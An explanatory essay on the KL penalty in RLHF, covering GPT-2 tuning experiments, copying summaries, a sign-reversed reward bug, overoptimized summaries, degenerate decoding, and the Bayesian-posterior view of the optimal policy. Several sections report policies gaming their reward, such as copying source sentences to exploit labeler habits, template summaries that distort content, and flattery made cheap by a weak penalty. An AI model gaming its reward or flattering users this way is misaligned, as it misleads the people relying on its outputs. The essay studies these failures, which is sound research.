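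They then tried an entropy bonus without the KL penalty. The samples now differed from one another but were still gibberish, made of fragments such as "prisingly" and the name "Liam", and the average score was about the same. This is good evidence for the separate roles that Jaques and colleagues proposed for the two terms. The entropy bonus restored some diversity but no fluency, so the term that rewards probable text must be mainly responsible for keeping the output readable.

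With the full penalty, the model tuned on the review classifier wrote readable and varied sentences, though some were still odd. In one continuation of a tense scene from a novel, a character declares love for "this whole room", which reads more like a customer review than fiction. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices for 77 per cent of passages. The penalty prevented gibberish and collapse onto one string, but it could not compensate for a reward that measured the wrong kind of positivity.

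Ziegler and colleagues also found that allowing a larger divergence raised reward but made the text less natural. They compared their policies with the best possible ones, which they calculated using the exact formula that Korbak and colleagues later interpreted as Bayesian inference. After the usual two million episodes, the trained policies earned clearly less reward than the best possible policies at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

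### Copying

On the summarization tasks, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. However, they preferred a program that returned the first three sentences of the source over the policy.

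Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the copying. First, the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. In their own check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries made only statements that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for the untuned model. Second, some labelers may have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. If so, the reward model had accurately learned the labelers' habits, and the policy was exploiting them.

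The models also copied selectively, and Ziegler and colleagues call them "smart copiers". The policy often started its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post, but it almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting or something like "okay".

The summaries were fluent, and because they followed their sources they differed from one post to the next. What had gone wrong was the content, at least by the standard of researchers who had hoped for real summaries. A KL penalty is a poor defence here because the untuned model already copied some of the time, and training reinforced the habit. When tuning started instead from a model that had first imitated human summaries, the share of copied sentences was only 6 per cent for Reddit and 30 per cent for news. The starting model thus had a large influence on which shortcut the policy took. (The less a model copied, the more it got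 wrong, so this was not simply an improvement.)

### The reversed reward

The best-known episode in the paper is a bug that Ziegler and colleagues introduced while reorganizing their code. It reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce positive text. They write that this would usually lead to incoherent output, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

This sounds as if the penalty should have started pushing the policy away from natural language, yet the paper reports the opposite. The likely explanation is that the two reversals cancelled out. The intended reward was

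$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Reversing the whole of $R$ gives $-r + \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which pays the policy for text that the reference model finds improbable. Reversing the penalty once more gives

$$R_{\text{bug}} = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The policy then seeks the lowest-rated text while the penalty still pulls it towards the reference model.

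The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. With the sign reversed, these continuations earned the highest reward, and the policy soon produced nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggest that any labeler should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

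The reward model in this case had correctly learned what people disliked, and the penalty kept the text natural as usual. The accident shows that this effect of the penalty depends little on the direction of the reward. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of continuation with probability $p$, and a policy writes only that kind, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. The policy's KL divergence is then $-\ln p$. At 10 nats, the target for the positive-text task, $p$ is about 1 in 22,000. A policy can therefore meet the target while producing only a kind of text that the reference model would write about once in 22,000 attempts. Any reward can determine which kind, and the text will be as fluent as the reference model's own examples of it.

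Gibberish would exceed the same KL limit. A policy that always returned one string of 24 tokens, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference model, would have a KL divergence of 166 nats from that model.

### Overoptimized summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. They first trained their reference model to imitate human summaries. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

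To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of theirs to tune a series of policies with different values of $\beta$. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the labelers' approval rose at first, then fell below what the reward model predicted and kept falling, until higher reward model scores went with worse summaries. Later studies of overoptimization found curves of this shape for reward models of many sizes.

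The paper includes samples from a policy at a divergence of about 250 nats. Summaries in this task were limited to roughly 48 tokens, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token. A typical token was about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

The samples all follow nearly the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent or a girlfriend's ex. They begin with someone "stubbornly" doing something, usually despite a reasonable compromise, followed by three question marks. A misspelled complaint about the harm this does in two areas of life comes next, then a profane demand that the behaviour change. Most samples end with a plea such as "pls halp".

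Diversity across prompts has suffered most in these summaries. Fluency has suffered less. The spelling and grammar are poor, but a person can still follow the summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues say that they reflect the rough gist of each post. The policy often distorts the content to fit the template. In one case, the human summary describes a man who wants to learn gymnastics, but the policy's summary describes him as stubbornly putting it off and damaging his fitness. In another, the human summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive online, but the policy's summary portrays her as snooping.

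Another test in the paper suggests where the pleas for help came from. Stiennon and colleagues took good summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 75 per cent of the time. The overoptimized policy had been trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, so the connection is plausible but not certain. Requests for advice are also common on Reddit, and over half of the training posts came from a single forum about relationships, so the reference model could easily write a plea for help, although the spelling "pls halp" would be unusual for it.

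The experiment shows that a strong enough penalty prevents this mixture of faults. It doesn't show which fault the penalty prevents first, because the curve measures only overall preference. Stiennon and colleagues collected separate ratings of coherence, accuracy and coverage for their main policies, and the tuned models beat the imitation-only ones on each. But those policies had a newer reward model as well as a moderate penalty, so the gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

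KL divergence is also an imperfect guide to the damage. Stiennon and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws $n$ summaries from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 6.6 nats even for $n = 2{,}048$. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers found their summaries about equally good, although the reinforcement-learning policy had the larger KL divergence.

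## 2019 to 2020: the most probable text turns out to be poor text

One of the two terms in the KL penalty rewards text that is probable under the reference model, and in the 2019 experiments with GPT-2 that term seems to have kept the tuned text readable. But more probable text is not always more realistic. Two other papers from 2019 found that the most probable texts are often repetitive or empty.

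### Repetition in GPT-2

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of choosing tokens from GPT-2 Large, the size of model that Ziegler and colleagues tuned. The model continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. Both search for probable texts, but neither is guaranteed to find the most probable one. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

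In one example, the prompt describes a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search continues it with text about a study by researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, then repeats the university's name over and over.

The table compares these methods with human text. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. The last column gives the share of texts that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

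| Source of text | Perplexity | Surprise per token (nats) | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

GPT-2 gave a typical token of human text a probability of about 8 per cent, and a typical token of beam-search text about 68 per cent. A more thorough search for probable text would therefore have moved further from human text, so an incomplete search does not explain the poor output. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, GPT-2 stopped right after the opening.

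Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. A writer may use a few predictable words in a row, but then has to tell the reader something new.

Text can also be too improbable. Pure sampling produced incoherent passages, including one about a migrating creature called an "umidauda". "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes this to the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but are together sampled often. It proposes nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 per cent. The output of nucleus sampling came closest to human text in perplexity.

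### Empty translations

Beam search only approximates the most probable text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translations under an English-to-German model. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one. They ran it on 2,169 sentences.

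The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Beam search with 10 partial translations never returned an empty translation, because it missed the most probable one 57.7 per cent of the time. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, while exact search scored 2.1. With a stronger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

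The problem grew with length, and for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was empty. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping at once, and that it gives each token of its most probable non-empty translation a probability of 0.75. If that translation has 20 tokens, its probability is about 1 in 300, much higher than that of the empty one. If it has 40 tokens, its probability is about 1 in 100,000, which is lower. Sampling from the model would still produce an empty translation only about once in 10,000 attempts, because the many acceptable translations share nearly all the rest of the probability.

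Excluding the empty translation didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still less than half as long. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, the most probable translation was good, and exact search scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0) on the part of the test set where they could run exact search.

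This is quite different from the result for GPT-2. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) describes the same contrast. Searching for probable text works very well for translation but produces incoherent and repetitive stories. There are many more ways to continue a story than to translate a sentence.

### The typical set

A biased coin shows why the number of choices matters. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a surprise of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ nats per flip. The average surprise over all sequences the coin produces is its entropy:

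$$H = -0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.67 \text{ nats per flip}$$

The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is only about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice nobody will ever see it. The roughly $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails together account for 8 per cent of the probability, and sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97 per cent.

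Information theorists call the sequences whose surprise is close to the entropy the typical set. For sequences $y$ of $n$ flips and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, it is

$$A_\epsilon = \left\{ y : \left| -\tfrac{1}{n} \ln p(y) - H \right| \le \epsilon \right\}$$

As $n$ grows, the probability that a sampled sequence falls in this set approaches 1. For the 60 per cent coin, the most probable sequence is outside the set when $\epsilon$ is below 0.16.

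The most probable sequence becomes much more ordinary when there are fewer real choices. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will land heads 100 times in a row in about 37 per cent of attempts. Translation at a fixed length is closer to this coin, while storytelling is closer to the first coin.

Words depend on one another, unlike coin flips, but the comparison roughly holds. GPT-2's samples averaged 3.12 nats per token, far above the beam-search texts' average of 0.39. Human text averaged 2.52 nats, so GPT-2's typical output was not fully realistic either.

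### The same weakness in images

Text consists of separate tokens, while pixel values can vary almost smoothly, so one might suspect that this is a peculiarity of text. It isn't. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact probability density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the surprise of other images in bits per dimension, meaning per colour value. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.)

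| Image | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2.389 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

Glow assigned a much higher likelihood to a blank grey square than to photographs like those it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the high likelihood of house-number photographs to their lower contrast. The pixel values in these photographs have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets of photographs.

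These results show a limit of the 2014 suggestion that a generative model could expose fooling images as improbable. Glow would easily have detected the ones that looked like static, but it would have missed a picture that was too plain.

Glow's densities are not quite the same as the probabilities of texts, because a density depends on how one measures the pixel values. But the paper also tested PixelCNN, which predicts pixel values one at a time from a fixed set of options, as a language model predicts tokens. PixelCNN also assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the weakness appears with both continuous and discrete outputs.

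Diffusion models also assign high likelihood to poor images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) removed the randomness from the later steps of ordinary diffusion sampling, which leads to images of higher likelihood. Depending on when they removed it, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. Images that contained less information, as measured by compressed file size, also had higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97 per cent. The images in that test included blurred copies, which probably strengthened the correlation.

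A related point came up in October 2022, in a dispute over the average-looking face at the centre of a generator's code space.

### The cost of a loop under a KL penalty

A KL penalty rewards probable text, but its entropy term also rewards variety, and the sum of the two is highest when the policy writes exactly as the reference model does. So the penalty never makes repetition better than ordinary, varied text. However, it can penalize repetition very little, because each repetition of a phrase can make the next more probable. Holtzman and colleagues also found this effect in GPT-2, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases sampled at random.

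The KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The reference model's predictions depend on that text, so if the policy has just written the same phrase four times, the reference model predicts a fifth, and writing it adds little to the KL penalty. Holtzman and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, but this follows from their result.

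As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a policy draws an ordinary five-token phrase from the same distribution as the reference model, then repeats it until the response is 200 tokens long. The reference model gives the first repeat a probability of 1 per cent, the next three 30, 70 and 90 per cent, and each later one 97 per cent. The first repeat adds 4.6 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, the next three together add 1.7, and the remaining 35 together add only 1.1. If every repeat had a probability of 1 per cent, the total would be 180 nats instead of 7.3.

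The next table compares the KL divergence of several policies that each generate 200 tokens. The figures for fixed beam-search and human texts use the average surprise that Holtzman and colleagues measured.

| What the policy writes | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| The same range of texts as the reference model | 0 |
| An ordinary phrase, then the same phrase to the end | 7.3 |
| One fixed beam-search text | 78 |
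| One fixed human text | 503 |
| One fixed string of tokens, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 1,382 |

The first two rows show that the penalty favours writing normally over looping, which has a KL divergence 7.3 nats higher. Comparing only the fixed texts can misleadingly suggest the opposite, because much of the divergence of a policy that always returns the same human text comes from its lack of variety. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main summarization model, the 7.3-nat difference equals 0.37 points of reward. A reward model that overrated looping text by half a point would therefore make looping score higher than writing normally under the full objective. For the fixed string of improbable tokens to do so, the reward model would have to overrate it by about 69 points.

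Training could also find such a loop fairly easily, since the reference model in this example would produce it about once in 1,500 responses. But at that rate annotators would sometimes see loops and mark them down, so the reward model is more likely to learn to penalize loops than to penalize gibberish.

Once a policy is in a repetition loop, the KL penalty favours staying in it. If the reference model assigns 97 per cent probability to another repeat, the KL penalty at that point is 3.5 nats for a policy that always breaks off and 0.03 nats for one that always continues. Average KL per token is also a poor warning sign, because it falls as the loop gets longer.

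Repetition may keep the penalty small even for nonsense. A five-token phrase in which every token has a 1 in 1,000 chance adds about 35 nats to the penalty the first time it appears. If the reference model then predicts repeats of it as readily as repeats of other phrases, the rest of the response adds little. Earlier estimates of the penalty for gibberish relied on every token staying improbable, which need not be true when the gibberish is repetitive.

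Silence can be cheap simply because it is probable. Where the empty translation is the most probable one, always returning it costs less than always returning any other. (A 2024 experiment found a policy in the role of a teacher falling silent at a low KL divergence.)

### Loops in recent models

Models from 2025 still loop under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on competition mathematics problems. It counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, which makes sampling close to greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37 per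 cent.

Training by imitation seems to contribute to looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the model it was trained to imitate, looped in only 4 per cent. Pipis and colleagues suggest that small models often cannot distinguish the right next step from several alternatives. Suppose the larger model takes the correct step 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact 30 per cent of the time. If the smaller model cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70 per cent evenly among the five, giving each 14 per cent. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding selects it repeatedly.

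Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger one. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that commercial models generally repeated themselves less than open ones, but most commercial models still scored above 15 per cent on its looping measure for numerical tasks designed to trigger loops. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus 4.1 series were exceptions. Numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1, where a model samples from its unaltered probabilities. These results predate most of the models released in 2026.

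The feedback that keeps the KL penalty for loops low is also still present. Pipis and colleagues report that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as the repetition goes on, and *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes greedy decoding that stays in a loop until it reaches the output length limit. But several of the instruction-tuned models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped very little. With such a reference model, a policy would probably incur a larger KL penalty for entering a loop than with GPT-2.

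## 2022: the tuned model as a posterior over texts

Whether a policy trained with a KL penalty still produces gibberish or loops depends on how the objective weighs reward against the reference model's probabilities. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues used as a benchmark gives this tradeoff exactly for the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues interpreted the same formula as a Bayesian posterior over texts.

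### Deriving the best policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The proof in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) compares every policy with one particular distribution. To build that distribution, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

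$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

Now substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

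The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *GIST* (2026) uses this identity in its work on training with checkable answers.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a related property to test for the optimum. Under the best policy, reward minus $\beta$ times the log ratio is the same for every response. In the earlier example with "yes" and "no" at even odds, a reward of 1 for "yes" and $\beta = 1$, the best policy answers "yes" 73 per cent of the time. For "yes", the reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.38 is 0.62. For "no", the reward is 0, but the log ratio is $-0.62$ because the policy gives this answer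 less often than the reference model does, so the result is also 0.62. Shifting probability from one answer to the other would therefore not improve the policy.

It is often easier to work with the odds between two responses $a$ and $b$, because $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Every $\beta$ points of reward that one response earns over another multiply its odds against that response by about 2.72. Adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the distribution, which suits a reward model trained only on comparisons. A response with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero, but a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small.

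### The prior and the evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same shape. Korbak and colleagues take $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence. (The mathematics is older. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, traces it to earlier work that treats control as a kind of inference.)

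The clearest case is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, sampling from the best policy is equivalent to drawing a text from the reference model, keeping it with that probability, and drawing again otherwise. A text that is 90 per cent likely to be inoffensive is three times as likely to be kept as one that is 30 per cent likely to be.

Differences between an ordinary reward model's scores have a probabilistic meaning, although the scores themselves are not log probabilities of anything definite. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{r(a) - r(b)}$ is the odds that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. At $\beta = 1$, the posterior odds of two responses are therefore their prior odds times the odds of winning a comparison. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds of winning are raised to the power 20, as if one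 learned preference were 20 independent pieces of evidence that all pointed the same way. That is a lot of trust to place in a reward model, especially on texts unlike those the annotators compared.

The collapse that Korbak and colleagues warn about is the limit of this process as $\beta$ approaches zero and the evidence overwhelms the prior. If several responses tie for the top score, the limiting policy divides the probability among them in proportion to the prior. With no penalty at all, any division among them is optimal, including one that returns the same response every time. Better exploration would not prevent this collapse, since training on texts drawn uniformly from all possible texts would give the same optimum.

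Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They argue that reward maximization without a KL term degrades the text, while Generative Distributional Control, which moves a model towards a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They therefore credit the target distribution for RLHF's success. Their argument is reasonable for diversity but weaker for fluency, because a target built from a reward model contains that model's errors and can consist mostly of gibberish.

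"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" makes its more useful contribution by separating the task of choosing a target distribution from the task of getting a model to match it. The reward may define a bad target even if the model matches it, and training may miss a good target.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference model writes ordinary text 90 per cent of the time, good text 9.99 per cent of the time and gibberish 0.01 per cent of the time. The reward model gives ordinary text 0 and good text 2, but mistakenly gives gibberish 10. The weight in the table is each kind of text's prior probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing it by the column's total of 3.841 gives that kind's share of the best policy's output.

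| Kind of text | Prior | Reward | Weight, $\beta = 1$ | Share, $\beta = 1$ | Share, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.900 | 23.4% | 75.9% |
| Good | 0.0999 | 2 | 0.738 | 19.2% | 22.9% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 10 | 2.203 | 57.3% | 1.3% |

At $\beta = 1$ more than half of the output is gibberish, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 4.8 nats. Doubling $\beta$ cuts the multiplier for gibberish from 22,026 to 148 and reduces gibberish to about 1.3 per cent of the output. The share of good text hardly changes, because its smaller score had little effect on that share to begin with.

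If we lower the prior probability of gibberish to $10^{-12}$ and give the difference to good text, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ produces 55 per cent ordinary text, 45 per cent good text, and gibberish about once in 74 million responses. The reward model's error is the same as before, but it is now harmless because gibberish is so unlikely under the prior.

This is the generative prior at its most effective, but the protection is thinner than a number like $10^{-12}$ suggests. Gibberish draws level with good text when

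$$\beta = \frac{r_{\text{gibberish}} - r_{\text{good}}}{\ln (p_{\text{good}} / p_{\text{gibberish}})}$$

where $p$ is the prior probability. With a prior of $10^{-4}$ for gibberish, this happens at a $\beta$ of 1.16. With a prior of $10^{-12}$ it happens at 0.32. Making gibberish a hundred million times rarer allows the developer to weaken the penalty by less than a factor of four, because only the logarithm of the prior counts. At $\beta = 0.05$ and a prior of $10^{-12}$, gibberish would need to outscore good text by only 1.3 points to draw level.

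### The match with classifier guidance

When the reward is $\ln p(c \mid x)$, the formula gives a target of the same form as the guidance target, with $1/\beta$ in place of the guidance scale $s$, so the earlier parallel between the two is exact.

| | Classifier guidance | KL-penalized language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | $p(x)$, the image generator | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the reference model |
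| Score | $\ln p(c \mid x)$ | $r(y)$ |
| Strength | $s$ | $1/\beta$ |
| Target, before rescaling | $p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^s$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ |

The match extends to the steps of generation. Let $h$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish a partial text. The best policy then chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \, \frac{h(y_{\le t})}{h(y_{<t})}$$

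so it favours a token, relative to the reference model, exactly when the token raises $h$. An ideally guided diffusion model adjusts each denoising step by the same kind of ratio, with a partly denoised image in place of a partial text. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) starts from the KL-penalized problem and arrives at classifier guidance by approximating the ideal step with a normal distribution. The weight on the KL penalty ends up dividing the gradient, just as $s = 1/\beta$ would suggest.

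Only the target matches. Guidance does not reach that target unless $s = 1$, even with a perfect classifier. According to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, this is because the classifier receives a noisy image and estimates an average probability over the clean images it could become. Guidance raises this average to the power $s$, whereas the correct procedure would raise each clean image's probability to the power $s$ and then average.

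Suppose one noisy image could become either of two equally likely pictures, which belong to the category with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Every picture that a second noisy image could become belongs to the category with probability 0.6. For $s = 2$, the correct values are the averages of the squared probabilities, 0.41 for the first image and 0.36 for the second, so the first should get more weight. Guidance instead squares the averages, which gives 0.25 and 0.36, so the second gets more weight.

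The same problem affects classifier-free guidance, a later variant that replaces the classifier with the difference between the generator's own predictions with and without a label. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a case where guidance provably samples from the wrong distribution even though every distribution involved is a bell curve. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews several such results, including a proof that in some simple settings strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of a category instead of toward its most probable region. RLHF scores finished responses, so it doesn't have this flaw. Its errors come from the reward model and incomplete training.

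Image guidance also has the advantage of a score with an upper limit, because a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1 and so its logarithm cannot exceed 0. If the classifier is completely sure about a fooling image and rates a genuine picture at 0.9, a guidance scale of 10 improves the fooling image's odds against the genuine picture by a factor of only $(1/0.9)^{10}$, or about 2.9. A reward model usually has no such limit. In the worked example, gibberish outscored good text by 8 points, which improved its odds by a factor of 2,981 at $\beta = 1$. This difference may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. If so, a language model tuned on an unbounded score may not be as stable.

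### The price of an event

The KL divergence also gives a price for any change in behaviour, whatever the reward. Take any kind of response, such as "contains a curse word" or "is written in French". Call it the event, and suppose that it has probability $p$ under the reference model and $z$ under the policy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into three parts:

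$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \left[ z \ln \frac{z}{p} + (1-z) \ln \frac{1-z}{1-p} \right] + z D_{\text{in}} + (1-z) D_{\text{out}}$$

The bracket depends only on how often the event happens. $D_{\text{in}}$ is the divergence between policy and reference model among responses inside the event, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the divergence among those outside it. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the policy keeps the reference model's proportions within each group. The bracket is therefore the lowest possible price. To make the event certain, set $z = 1$, and the bracket becomes

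$$D_{\text{KL}} \ge \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

The reversed-reward accident of 2019 illustrated this KL divergence for one way of producing only a certain kind of text, and the derivation shows that no other way has a smaller divergence. At 10 nats, that kind of text can be as rare as 1 in $e^{10}$, or 22,026, under the prior, and at 20 nats as rare as 1 in 485 million. Producing the 1-in-22,026 kind half the time takes only 4.3 nats.

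*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple method that draws responses from the reference model until one reaches a threshold score. The resulting policy has the minimum KL divergence from the reference model of any policy whose responses always reach that threshold. If a fraction $p$ of the reference model's responses reach it, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ and the search takes $1/p$ draws on average. The divergence in nats is therefore the natural logarithm of the average number of draws, so a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to about 22,000 draws.

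The KL penalty for always giving one kind of response depends on the total probability of that kind under the reference model. Any particular flattering answer may be extremely improbable, but if one answer in 20 flatters the user, a policy can always flatter with a KL divergence of only 3 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 points of reward. For a kind of answer with probability 1 in 22,026, the divergence is 10 nats and the penalty is still only half a point. If the reward model overrates such answers by slightly more than that, always giving them scores better than leaving the reference model unchanged.

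The KL penalty applies to good changes in behaviour as much as to bad ones. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still fails 31 per cent of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that an ordinary KL penalty always leaves some such gap, which is one argument for weakening the penalty when the reward is reliable.

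### Best-of-n as a search

Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. It is the most literal search through a generative prior. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and returns only responses that the model generated.

To see how far this moves the output distribution, rank each response by the fraction $u$ of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If there are very many possible responses and no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws then has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence from the reference model is

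$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln \left( n u^{n-1} \right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for years, including Stiennon and colleagues in their 2020 comparison with reinforcement learning. For example, if we flip a fair coin $n$ times and choose heads whenever it appears, the divergence from a single flip never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with $n$.

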